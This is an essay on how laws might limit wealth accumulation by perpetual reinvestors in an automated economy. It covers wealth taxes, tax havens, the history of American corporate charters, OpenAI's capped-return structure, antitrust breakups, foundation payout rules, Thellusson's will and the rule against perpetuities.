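A tax on owners is harder to avoid by moving factories than a tax on their companies. In 2024 Brazil, which then chaired the G20 group of large economies, asked Gabriel Zucman to design a worldwide version of the minimum tax on fortunes that France later debated. Zucman proposed that the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in taxes each year, wherever their companies were located. He estimated that this would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year. Not every country would have to join, because participating countries could tax owners who moved to a country that hadn't joined.

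At a 5 percent return, a 2 percent tax is within the range that could hold wealth shares steady, but at a 100 percent return it would have little effect on them. In July 2024 the G20's finance ministers promised to cooperate on taxing the very rich but adopted no common tax, and the American treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, saw no need to negotiate one. The French parliament's votes in 2026 suggest that even the proposal's home country isn't ready to adopt the tax before others do.

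The United States also taxes its citizens wherever they live, which almost no other country does. An American reinvestor who moves to a tax haven still has to file an American tax return. Escaping for good means giving up citizenship, which can trigger an exit tax. This policy would work well for a country whose passport people want to keep, but it works less well on companies, which can change where they are registered.

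Taxing companies where they sell would avoid that problem, since customers rarely move abroad to lower a company's taxes. A government could tax a share of a group's worldwide profits equal to its country's share of the group's sales. Countries have argued for years about a modest version of this for digital companies, and Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that they have now asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work.

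Sales are a good tax base while companies get their revenue from consumers. In an economy of reinvestors, companies would increasingly sell machines to each other, as in Critch's production web. A robot maker that sold only to robot factories in the same tax haven would have no sales in the countries where people lived, so those countries could tax none of its profit. The sales tax base would shrink as a share of the economy for the same reason that the base of a consumption tax would.

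The United Nations is negotiating a broader convention on tax cooperation, which it aims to finish in 2027. Developing countries pushed for it because they saw the OECD as a club of rich countries, and the tax news site RegFollower reports that critics think the American exemption has shifted momentum further toward the UN. Some governments want the convention to require members to renegotiate older tax treaties that conflict with it, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. This requirement would give the convention real force, but the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The European Union and the United Kingdom oppose a change that would stop companies from shifting profits on paper to tax havens, according to Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026). The network, which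 campaigns for the change, says they are giving up their share of $394 billion.

A country could also act alone by stopping capital from leaving. In Wilson's survey, closing the borders to capital works as well as a treaty, because taxed capital then can't leave. The finding about countries that restrict capital flows fits this. But a closed country gives up foreign investment and much foreign technology, and it can't stop reinvestors abroad from outgrowing it.

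### A haven too big to punish

So far, large countries have been able to force tax havens to cooperate when they really wanted to. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 percent tax on payments to any foreign bank that didn't report its American customers. Switzerland, which had guarded its bank secrecy for generations, gave in. Trammell points out that cutting off a haven does little harm to other countries and far more to the haven, because its small population keeps its economy small.

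Full automation would remove the limit that population sets. Suppose reinvestors own half of the world's capital, reinvest everything and put all their new investment in one haven, which starts with almost nothing. Everyone else reinvests half of their returns at home, and nothing wears out. The haven then has as much capital as the rest of the world combined after

t = 2 ln(2)/r

years. That is about 28 years at a 5 percent return and about 17 months at 100 percent. If the reinvestors start with only 5 percent of the world's capital, it takes 118 years or six years. By then the haven could threaten other countries with sanctions, or with an army.

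Trammell bases this worry on Tom Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which is about the leading AI powers, not havens. Once output can buy more AI workers, which produce more output, growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger. Suppose two isolated economies have growth rates proportional to their size, and one starts out twice as large and growing twice as fast as the other. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, it is eleven times the size of the smaller.

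This calculation counts against a small haven because it starts out smaller than the rest of the world. Trade makes its position worse, because countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter, and could plausibly pass half through its lead in AI. A haven would have to reach that share using other countries' capital, and those countries would see it happening.

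Those countries could stop selling it chips, which it would have no substitute for at an early stage. They could also keep up by copying. Technologies spread through sales, spies and departing employees, and Davidson expects firms in many countries to use the leader's AI to build robots in their own factories. Davidson is least sure about copying, since a determined government might keep its inventions secret. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong thinks secrecy will get much easier once AIs do the research and no human knows enough to leak it. The commenter also thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo.

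Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with a temporary lead might be able to make it permanent by claiming most of the rest. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system. Moving first might give it a decisive advantage, but other countries might see the danger and limit its share to 60 percent.

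A haven therefore becomes too strong to punish only if other countries let it grow. To prevent this, they would have to act while it still depended on their chips and trade. Trammell hopes AI will help governments catch cheating and commit to punishing it. Without that help, governments have been slow to act together. They agreed on the 15 percent minimum tax in October 2021, but the first countries didn't begin to charge it until January 2024.

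## Corporate charters: how legislatures limited companies and then stopped

American legislatures once used corporate charters to limit how big companies got, what they did and how long they lasted. Between about 1890 and 1930, most legislatures gave up the main limits on size, partly because companies could get charters without those limits from other states. A company can take its charter from one state and keep its workers, machines and customers in another, so a state that sells charters needs only a filing office, unlike a tax haven, which has to attract factories or their owners.

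### What a charter granted and withheld

A charter is a state's permission for a group of people to act as a single legal person. The jurist Simeon Baldwin described this as a right to trade in the name, and at the risk, of an artificial person. The corporation owns the property, signs the contracts, and continues to exist when a founder dies. Its shareholders usually lose no more than they invested, whereas ordinary partners are personally liable for their firm's debts.

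Early legislatures granted this privilege to businesses sparingly. U.S. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), a case about a Florida tax on chain stores, wrote that legislators feared monopoly, the subjection of labor to capital, and owners that never die. The last fear came from mortmain ("dead hand"), the permanent possession of land by bodies such as the medieval church. The church, one of the closest older parallels to a reinvestor, had no heirs to divide its estates and seldom sold them, so they tended to grow.

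The limits varied from state to state, but these were typical:

| Subject | Example | What the limit prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | New York's 1811 law covered only listed products, such as textiles, glass and iron | Expansion into other industries |
| Capital | $100,000 under the same law | Raising more money from shareholders |
| Land | 500 acres for mining companies in most of Maryland, until 1918 | Buying up a district |
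| Lifespan | 20, 30 or 50 years | Permanent accumulation |
| Debt | Often no more than the company's capital | Growth on borrowed money |
| Shares in other companies | Generally forbidden | Control of one company by another |

States enforced these rules in several ways. An attorney general could ask a court to dissolve a company that broke its charter, and courts could refuse to enforce contracts outside the company's stated purpose. In *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, Hilt (2017) found that just over half of the laws in force in 1860 required annual reports. Most states also made directors personally liable for certain violations, such as borrowing more than the law allowed.

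The cap on capital applied to the stock a company issued, not the profits it kept, so a company could grow past the cap by reinvesting. In 1916 Michigan capped a manufacturer's capital at $25 million, but the Ford Motor Company had $2 million of stock and over $130 million of assets. Henry Ford wanted to put most of the profits into expansion. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company and wanted dividends, sued. In 1919 Michigan's supreme court ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million but let the expansion go ahead. Nobody would have sued if every shareholder had preferred growth.

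Charter limits also applied to each company, not to its owners' total wealth, so a rich person could own shares in fifty companies that each stayed under its own cap.

### From special favors to general laws

At first every company needed its own act of the legislature to incorporate, so legislators could sell their votes. In 1812 New York's governor suspended the legislature for weeks amid charges that promoters of a new bank were bribing members to vote for its charter.

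New York had already tried another method in an 1811 law that let anyone who wanted to make the listed products incorporate by filing a certificate. Each company could have up to $100,000 of capital and nine directors, and it would last 20 years. Hilt thinks the aim was probably to encourage American manufacturing while trade restrictions kept out foreign goods. Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois copied the law and later repealed their versions.

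This method, general incorporation, returned when Pennsylvania passed a law in 1836 and Connecticut and Michigan followed in 1837. It spread quickly after 1845, and by 1860, 27 of the 32 states and organized territories had such a law for manufacturers. Many states also banned special charters in their constitutions so that legislators could no longer trade them for favors or money.

Support came mainly from Jacksonian Democrats, who hated legal privilege but disagreed about the remedy. In Iowa they opened incorporation to nearly everyone, with an 1847 law that set no limit on capital and left companies to govern themselves, though it kept a 20-year limit on their lifespan. Wisconsin's Democrats instead made incorporation unattractive by holding shareholders liable for all their company's debts and giving each shareholder one vote, regardless of how many shares they owned. The state dropped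 both rules in 1858.

Equal access had its own limits. Georgia opened its law only to "free white citizens", and Maryland barred free Black people from forming corporations.

Restrictions continued under general incorporation laws. In 1860, 41 percent of these laws still capped capital, and Hilt's regional figures imply that about three-quarters limited a company's lifespan. Where the state constitution still permitted special charters, a company that wanted more than the general law allowed had to ask the legislature for one.

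### New Jersey and Delaware sell charters

Hilt notes that before the Civil War, a company couldn't easily operate in a state that hadn't chartered it, so a lenient charter from another state was of little use to a company in a strict one. This barrier had weakened by the 1880s. In the six years to January 1889, West Virginia chartered 330 companies whose main offices were elsewhere, many of them in Washington, New York and Pennsylvania.

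New Jersey offered companies the more valuable right to own shares in other companies. It began to allow this in 1888 and made it a general power in 1893, so holding companies became practical. A holding company exists to own shares in other firms, and can control a firm with just over half of the votes. In 1890 New York's highest court ruled against the sugar trust, in which the owners of rival refineries had handed their shares to a common board. Trusts like it could reorganize as New Jersey corporations and carry on.

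New York loosened its own laws to compete with New Jersey. It removed its cap on capital in 1890. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, partly because the company would otherwise have incorporated in New Jersey. Later that year the state gave companies wider power to own each other's shares. New York still lost business, and by 1904 the seven largest trusts in the country all had New Jersey charters.

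Grandy (1989), in *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929*, describes New Jersey as trading liberal corporate law for incorporation fees and franchise taxes, the yearly charges a company pays to keep its charter. In the first seven months of 1899, the state chartered 1,336 companies with over $2 billion of authorized capital. At the filing fee of 20 cents per $1,000, they would have paid about $400,000, before any franchise tax. According to an 1894 legal treatise that Brandeis quotes, New Jersey ran its government "very largely" on money from New York enterprises. In 1905 Governor Franklin Murphy boasted that the people had contributed nothing directly to the state's income, though railroad taxes also helped make that possible.

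Delaware passed its own general incorporation law on 10 March 1899, modeled on New Jersey's but with lower charges. The legal historian Samuel Arsht, quoted in *how delaware became a corporate tax haven*, credits the law to a small group who saw "the possibilities of large revenues". According to the encyclopedia article *Delaware General Corporation Law*, the group also planned to start a company of its own to sell services to businesses that incorporated in Delaware.

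Woodrow Wilson became governor of New Jersey in 1911 and told the legislature that the state gave out charters far too freely. In February 1913, two weeks before Wilson became president, New Jersey passed seven laws, called the "Seven Sisters", which among other things banned companies from owning shares in other companies. New incorporations moved to Delaware. In 1917 a state commission recommended repealing the laws, arguing that they had cost New Jersey revenue with "no gain to the people of the country", and the legislature did so.

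Repealing the Seven Sisters did not bring the chartering business back to New Jersey. Of 92 holding companies active on the New York Stock Exchange in 1928, 44 had Delaware charters, all granted since 1910. Only two had New Jersey charters granted in that time. Grandy links Delaware's rise to changes in New Jersey's economy, so the Seven Sisters may have hastened a decline that would have happened anyway.

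### Did competition remove the limits?

Brandeis argued in his dissent that the large industrial states still believed in limiting companies but came to see their limits as futile, because companies could avoid them by incorporating in other states. Smaller states wanted the incorporation fees, which led to a race "not of diligence, but of laxity". By the early 1930s, 200 corporations directly controlled about a quarter of the nation's wealth, and Brandeis wrote that such companies could sometimes "dominate the state".

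The best evidence for this account comes from officials who explained their decisions at the time. A Massachusetts committee gave the loss of charters to other states as a reason for the state's 1903 reform. In 1921 Michigan's governor complained that most of the state's businesses were incorporating elsewhere and coming back as out-of-state companies. Michigan removed its cap on capital that year. (Officials do, of course, have a motive to blame the neighbors for a decision that local businesses also wanted.)

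Historians have since questioned this account. In their *Introduction* to a book on corporations and democracy, Lamoreaux and Novak complain that much of the public argument about corporations relies on outdated history. Chausovsky's *State Regulation of Corporations in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2007) directly criticizes the "New Jersey thesis".

Hilt found that fewer than half of the general incorporation laws for manufacturers capped capital in 1860, which weakens Brandeis's claim that such caps were "long universal". Connecticut stopped limiting companies' lifespans in 1837, decades before New Jersey began chartering companies for revenue. Lawmakers sometimes removed restrictions solely because they wanted equal access to incorporation.

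Large industry also needed more capital than the old laws allowed. A company limited to $100,000 could run a cotton mill but couldn't build a steelworks. Brandeis acknowledged that business expansion had created an "irresistible demand" for charters. In a 1985 book on the mergers around 1900, Lamoreaux traced them mainly to price wars among firms that had expensive machinery and had to keep producing even at a loss. New Jersey gave those firms a convenient way to combine but didn't cause the price wars.

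These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Industrial growth would probably have led most states to raise their caps, whatever New Jersey did. Competition between states mattered most for voters who had heard the case against a limit and still wanted one. Missouri kept a cap of $50 million until 1927, but by then a Missouri business that wanted to exceed it could incorporate in Delaware.

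### Why one lenient state is enough

A charter limit fails when at least one jurisdiction sells charters without the limit and the others let companies chartered there do business on equal terms. Companies can leave within weeks because only the charter has to move, much faster than the factories could in the earlier example of tax competition.

American states could bar out-of-state companies from purely local business, but not from trading across state lines. Virginia barred out-of-state public service companies, such as railroads and express carriers, from local business, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1931. California made shareholders of some out-of-state companies liable for the companies' debts under its own rules.

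Most states didn't shut out New Jersey's companies, because they would have lost the companies' jobs and goods and could expect retaliation. From 1894, New Jersey imposed on other states' companies whatever taxes and conditions those states imposed on New Jersey's. Courts generally recognized an out-of-state charter even when the company did all its business in the court's own state.

Florida's chain store tax, by contrast, applied to every company that ran stores in the state, wherever it had incorporated, so a Delaware charter didn't exempt a chain. The owner of a single store paid $5 a year, while a chain with 100 stores across several counties paid an average of $33.65 per store. The Supreme Court struck down only the higher rates for chains in more than one county, and a chain could escape the rest of the tax only by giving up its Florida customers.

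A limit on where a company operates is therefore more durable than a limit in its charter, at least while the company needs something in that place. Such a limit, like a tax on sales, would weaken if companies came to sell mainly to each other.

The same thing happened in Europe with a much smaller limit. Denmark required new private companies to have 200,000 kroner of capital, about $30,000. A Danish couple avoided this by registering a company called Centros in England, which had no such minimum, and then asked to open a branch in Denmark. The Danish authorities refused, but in 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that they had to allow the branch. Thousands of German businesses then registered in England, and in 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needs only one euro of capital.

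A single law for the whole market would close this route. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft both supported federal charters for large companies, but Congress never made them compulsory. Such a law would have shifted the problem to competition between countries.

### Delaware's law of 2025

Legal scholars still argue about whether charter competition is a race to the bottom or to the top. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that it was a race to the bottom, because managers choose where to incorporate and Delaware attracts them with laws that protect them from shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in a badly governed company, which gives managers a reason to choose a state with good laws.

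Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth about 5 percent more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian reported in 2004 that the advantage had disappeared. Both sides judge the race between states by its effect on shareholders, not by the effect on everyone else that concerned Brandeis. A law that is excellent for shareholders could also be excellent for reinvestors.

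Delaware's small size may be part of its appeal. Hilt mentions the theory that a small state that depends on charter fees can't risk turning against the companies that pay them. According to *Delaware General Corporation Law*, these fees supply two-fifths of the state's budget. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies have Delaware charters, so the legislature of a state with about a million people writes the internal rules for most big companies. Voters in other states can influence those rules only through Congress, which can override them.

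That arrangement came under strain in January 2024, when a Delaware judge canceled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion. (The state's supreme court restored it in December 2025.) Musk urged other companies to leave, and in June 2024 Tesla's shareholders voted to move its charter to Texas. Dropbox later moved its charter to Nevada, and Coinbase chose Texas.

Delaware responded in March 2025 with a law that makes it harder to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Approval by either independent directors or the other shareholders now protects most such deals in court, whereas judges had often required both. The law also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. In May, Texas let listed companies stop shareholders with less than 3 percent of the stock from suing on the company's behalf.

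The sequence closely resembles New York's concessions of the 1890s, but the states are now competing over how much power controlling owners have over other owners. None of them offers voters a limit on a company's size.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI capped its investors' returns, though no legislature required it to. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and in 2019 created a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money. Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit "for the benefit of humanity". Later investors reportedly had lower caps, including a cap of 20 times on Microsoft's first billion dollars.

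If an early investor's $10 million stake grew to $10 billion, the cap would give the investor $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $9 billion. A stake growing 10 percent a year takes 48 years to reach 100 times its original value, while one that doubles every year takes less than seven. A cap like this therefore takes effect sooner as returns rise, whereas a wealth tax at a fixed rate becomes less effective.

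Even so, the cap would do little to stop a reinvestor, because it applies to one investment and an investor who reaches it can put the money into another company. Weiss adds that some investors care less about capped profits than about other benefits. A large technology company may want early access to the models or earn money by selling OpenAI computing power. Weiss also expects capped investors to resist strategies, including stricter safety standards, that give up value now for later gains.

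When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, investors made the funding conditional on removing the cap within two years. OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would also have ended the nonprofit's control. In April 2025, a group that included three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the restructuring.

Both attorneys general had power over the plan because they supervise what charities do with their assets, and OpenAI's parent was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California. In May, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general let the revised plan proceed in October after securing further terms. Under those terms, for example, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model.

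They did not preserve the cap. OpenAI announced that all shareholders now held ordinary stock that grows in value with the company. This leaves no obvious way to limit their returns, although critics noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares in place of its claim to all returns above the caps.

Most companies are not controlled by a charity, so they can drop a promise of this kind without an attorney general's approval. Musk's AI company, xAI, began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which commits to a public purpose as well as profit. It gave up that status in 2024 without announcing it.

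## Antitrust and limits on holding and accumulating

A federal law covers a company wherever it is chartered, so companies can't avoid it by chartering in a different state. Congress has passed such laws against large owners several times. Antitrust law restrains power over a market, such as the power to set the price of oil. Other laws have capped how much one owner may hold, or how long a fortune may grow before someone has to spend it.

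Antitrust law alone would not stop a reinvestor from accumulating more. An owner with 5 percent of every industry in the country has no monopoly in any of them, and would probably still have none if that share grew to 20 percent.

### Breakups that kept the owners whole

In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil, which refined most of the country's oil, into 34 companies. Shareholders received the same fraction of each of the other companies as they owned of the parent, so the order changed nobody's share of the business. John D. Rockefeller's share was about a quarter. The biographer Ron Chernow puts Rockefeller's fortune at roughly $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. Cars were raising the demand for gasoline, and investors discovered how profitable the separate companies were once each published its own accounts.

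The telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks on 1 January 1984 to settle a government lawsuit. The networks became seven regional companies. Shareholders kept their AT&T shares and received one share in each new company for every ten they held. Competition lowered the price of long-distance calls, a result antitrust law is meant to achieve. By the end of 2006, though, one of the seven had bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and had taken the AT&T name.

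Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, use Standard Oil to argue that markets and democratic governments undo early concentrations of wealth. Neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world today. Owners tend to sell a resource to whoever can use it best, and an owner who hoards it gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute.

This argument is good for companies but weaker for owners. A reinvestor who sells an oil field at a good price can spend the money on robot factories. Rockefeller gave away about half a billion dollars and left much of the rest to a family that divided it, but a reinvestor would neither give a fortune away nor leave it to be divided.

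### Google, Meta and Amazon in late 2026

According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American courts have recently rejected all three of the government's attempts to break up large technology companies, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

In 2024 a judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, but a year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed. The government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others in return for being the default search engine (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states in the case argue that without a ban Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).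 Google and the Justice Department asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

A second case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. The government and 17 states wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and the program that publishers use to manage their ad space (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*). Judge Leonie Brinkema had found in 2025 that Google illegally tied the two together, but in September 2026 she refused to order a sale, calling it "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). Google must instead make its products work with those of its rivals.

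The Department of Justice (2026) described this as "substantial relief". Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law but left it with its "competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs in favor of a breakup. Google has appealed in this case too, and publishers are suing it separately in New York.

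In November 2025, the Federal Trade Commission lost its case against Meta over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and it is asking an appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

Even if the government won all these cases, the rulings would change who competes with whom but would hardly slow a reinvestor. A forced sale, like any fully compensated seizure, would have left Google free to invest the proceeds elsewhere. According to the Justice Department, Brinkema's ruling accepts that a remedy should deny a monopolist the fruits of its illegal conduct, including profits. That principle comes closest to a limit on wealth, but it covers only gains from breaking the law, not those a reinvestor makes by building better robots.

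### The electricity pyramids

Congress went further against the owners of electric utilities. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the country's privately owned electricity business, often through several layers. Suppose an investor owns just over half of a holding company, which owns just over half of another, and so on down to the power company. If nobody borrows, each dollar the investor puts in controls about $8 worth of the power company with two layers of holding companies, and about $64 worth with five.

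The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 banned more than two layers of holding companies. With narrow exceptions, it also required each group to keep only a single connected utility system and sell or distribute the rest. Utilities fought the law in court for a decade and lost. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

The law achieved its aims. It took little of the owners' wealth, because they received shares or cash for what they gave up, but it greatly reduced how much of other people's money they could control. This loss of control matters to a majority that fears the reinvestors' power as well as their growth.

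Congress loosened the act in 1992 and repealed it in 2005, after utilities and investors argued that it was outdated and kept money out of the industry. Berkshire Hathaway was one beneficiary. It paid one dividend in the six decades that Warren Buffett ran it, and is about as close to a reinvestor as any large public company. Berkshire had owned most of the value of the utility group MidAmerican since 2000 but held less than 10 percent of the votes, so the act did not cover it. It converted its stake into voting control within days of the repeal taking effect in February 2006.

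### What a 5 percent payout does

In 1969 Congress limited both the holdings and the growth of private foundations. Many legislators suspected that rich families were using them to keep control of companies without paying tax, while giving little to charity.

A foundation, together with its donors and their relatives, may generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares. If a donation puts it over the limit, the foundation usually has five years to sell the excess, and it faces a penalty of up to 200 percent of the excess if it doesn't. This rule makes it hard for a foundation to control a company, but it doesn't limit the foundation's total wealth, because the foundation can hold small stakes in many companies.

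Owners have also found ways around the rule. In 2018 Congress exempted foundations that own all of a company and give all its profits to charity, an exception written with the food company Newman's Own in mind. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family gave 98 percent of its shares to a type of nonprofit that the rule doesn't cover.

The other rule makes foundations pay money out. The original version required them to distribute all their income or a set percentage of their assets, whichever was more. During the inflation of the 1970s, foundations complained that this was shrinking their endowments, and in 1981 Congress dropped the income requirement. Since then the minimum has been 5 percent of assets.

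The change makes a large difference at high returns. The table shows how much a foundation grows in ten years if it pays out only the minimum each year, calculated on its assets at the start of that year.

| Required payout | Growth at a 5% return | Growth at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 5% of assets | None | 795-fold |
| All income, or 5% of assets if that is more | None | None |

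The present minimum payout equals a foundation's whole return if it earns 5 percent a year, so the foundation stops growing. If it earns 100 percent, the payout is only a twentieth of the return, and the foundation still nearly doubles every year. Trammell calls the minimum "close to meaningless" at such returns unless Congress raises it.

The older rule would have limited a foundation's growth at any rate of return, provided the return came as income. It didn't count long-term gains, so a foundation could have kept growing by owning companies that paid no dividends.

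Even the current rule has gaps. A foundation can count reasonable administrative costs toward the 5 percent, as well as grants to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that federal law doesn't require anyone to empty.

### Peter Thellusson's will

The closest historical precedent for a growth-maximizing principal is a dead man, Peter Thellusson, who came to London from a Swiss banking family in 1760 with £12,000. He grew rich from banking, shipping and sugar. *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)* (Seymour and Haggerty, 2010) describes his large loans to Caribbean plantations that relied on slavery. When he died in 1797, he was worth perhaps £700,000 or £800,000.

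His will gave his widow a little over £2,000 a year and his children modest sums. It put the rest, about £600,000, in a trust. The trustees had to spend the income on land, and the income from that land on more land, until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive or in the womb at his death had died. There were nine of them, including unborn twins. The trustees would then divide everything among the eldest male descendants of his three sons, so nobody alive in 1797 could receive any of the accumulated fortune.

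The will set an end date, which a pure reinvestor would not, but it was far enough away to cause alarm. One calculation put the fortune at more than £19 million after 70 years at 5 percent, which is what £600,000 becomes when compounded twice a year. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, cites estimates of up to £38.4 million. By comparison, the government's loan from the Bank of England in 1790 was £500,000.

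The family sued, and in 1799 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will unkind and illiberal but ruled it legal. Within months he brought a bill to Parliament to prevent similar wills. He said several lawyers already had instructions to draw up more of them. The Scottish Law Commission recounts the case in a paper on trust law and quotes Lord Hawkesbury's fear of "too great a mass of property" in one person's hands, to the "danger and injury of the State". The bill passed by 50 votes to 3.

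The Accumulations Act of 1800 allowed a trust to accumulate income for only one of four periods:

- the life of the person who set it up
- 21 years after that person's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at that death
- the childhood of whoever would otherwise be entitled to the income

Any income meant to be accumulated for longer went instead to the people who would have received it without the instruction to accumulate it. The act didn't apply to Thellusson's own trust, which the House of Lords upheld in 1805.

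The last of the nine died in 1856, when the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds. The trust's shorter life explains only part of the shortfall, because £600,000 at 5 percent would still have grown to £10.7 million in 59 years. The lawsuits produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. Even if the trust had paid the full cost on the first day, its final value would have been only £2.7 million lower.

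Poor returns and running costs must account for most of the rest. Lord Brougham observed in 1831 that the estate's yearly income had risen from nearly £20,000 to only about £22,000 since Thellusson's death. The initial return was little more than 3 percent, and the trustees can't have reinvested much of the income successfully. Sitkoff notes that such trusts, especially those supervised by a court, paid fees and commissions that ordinary owners avoided.

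Benjamin Franklin's experiment went somewhat better. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. Each fund was to grow for a century, pay out most of its money, and then grow for another century. By 1990 the Boston fund held less than $5 million and the Philadelphia fund less than half as much.

Sitkoff concludes that a trust can amass disproportionate wealth only by outperforming all other investments, which is nearly impossible. This overlooks saving, because a trust that earns the same return as everyone else will still outgrow them if it reinvests all its returns and they spend half of theirs. Thellusson's trust failed because so much of its money went to the people who managed it, the people who sued it and the courts. An obedient AI trustee could work for almost nothing and would have no relatives to favor. Trammell expects rich people to invest more in ways to restrict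 their heirs' spending after full automation, when a family that spends its fortune could never earn it back.

More encouragingly, Parliament changed the law within three years of Thellusson's death, while the fortune was still small. But its members were landowners who saw a banker's family buying its way into their class, and few ordinary people could vote in parliamentary elections.

### Dead hands

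Medieval kings had already faced owners who never died. A lord collected payments when a tenant died or left a child as heir. A monastery did neither, so the lord lost those payments once land went to the church. In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain let lords seize land given to a religious house, but the crown then sold exemptions. Donors also gave land to friends who held it for the church's benefit, until Parliament banned this in 1391. The church remained one of England's largest landowners until Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries.

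Families used entails to keep land in the family. An heir could live on the estate and spend the income but couldn't sell the land or choose who inherited it. An entail therefore preserved a fortune without making it compound. By the late fifteenth century, English courts let heirs break entails through a staged lawsuit, and families later replaced them with settlements that each generation had to renew. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) presents these devices as earlier answers to the problem perpetual trusts now pose.

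The rule against perpetuities, which dates from a case of the 1680s, limits how far ahead an owner can decide who gets the property. Ownership must be settled no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. Thellusson's will was legal because it kept within this limit.

American states have largely dismantled the rule to attract business, much as they did with charter limits. A family can set up a trust in another state by hiring a trustee there, without moving. Sitkoff counted 20 states that had abolished the rule for trusts by 2005, and estimated that they had drawn in about $100 billion by 2003. Tax was a large part of the attraction, because since 1986 federal law has let the rich put a limited sum into a trust that then escapes estate tax for as long as the trust lasts.

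Minnesota raised its limit on how long a trust can last from 90 years to 500 for trusts created from 1 August 2025. Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, published by a law firm, says this lets the state compete with more than 30 others that already allow trusts to last beyond 90 years. South Dakota has no limit. At a 5 percent return, before taxes and fees, a dollar grows to $81 in 90 years and to about $39 billion in 500.

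Jersey and Guernsey, which also sell trust services, abolished their limits in 2006 and 2007. In 2009 England replaced its rule with a fixed limit of 125 years and dropped the limits on accumulation that Parliament had introduced because of Thellusson. The Scottish Law Commission proposed abolishing Scotland's limits too, arguing that the old fear of great estates with political power no longer seemed valid, which was a reasonable view when labor still limited what capital could earn.

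High returns would weaken even the old limits. Over the 21 years that the 1800 act allowed, a fortune grows less than threefold at a 5 percent annual return, but two-million-fold at 100 percent.

### A company that never dies

Suppose the founder of a company leaves it to a foundation, with instructions that an AI should enlarge the company forever. The company would have no human owner, so nobody could inherit, divide or squander it. Existing law allows something similar. A Danish foundation holds about 77 percent of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, although that foundation makes large grants.

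Antitrust law would apply to such a company, but a breakup would achieve little if the same foundation owned all the pieces and gave them the same instructions. The rule against perpetuities wouldn't apply to the company's own property, because the company already owns it and no one else is due to take ownership later. The limits on accumulation were written for families, and in the late 1970s an English court held, in a case about the company Dodwell, that they didn't cover a trust set up by a corporation.

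Governments can tax owners that never die by charging inheritance tax at fixed intervals. Germany taxes family foundations every 30 years as if the property had passed to two children, and Britain charges many trusts up to 6 percent every ten years. But these taxes would barely slow an owner with very high returns. At a 100 percent annual return, a trust that paid the full British charge would still grow 963-fold in a decade, compared with 1,024-fold without it.

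Mortmain law could work better, because it restricted what a certain kind of owner could acquire and didn't depend on anyone's death or on the rate of return. A modern version might require companies without human owners to get a license before they buy land or chips. Governments would probably be tempted to sell the licenses, as medieval kings were.

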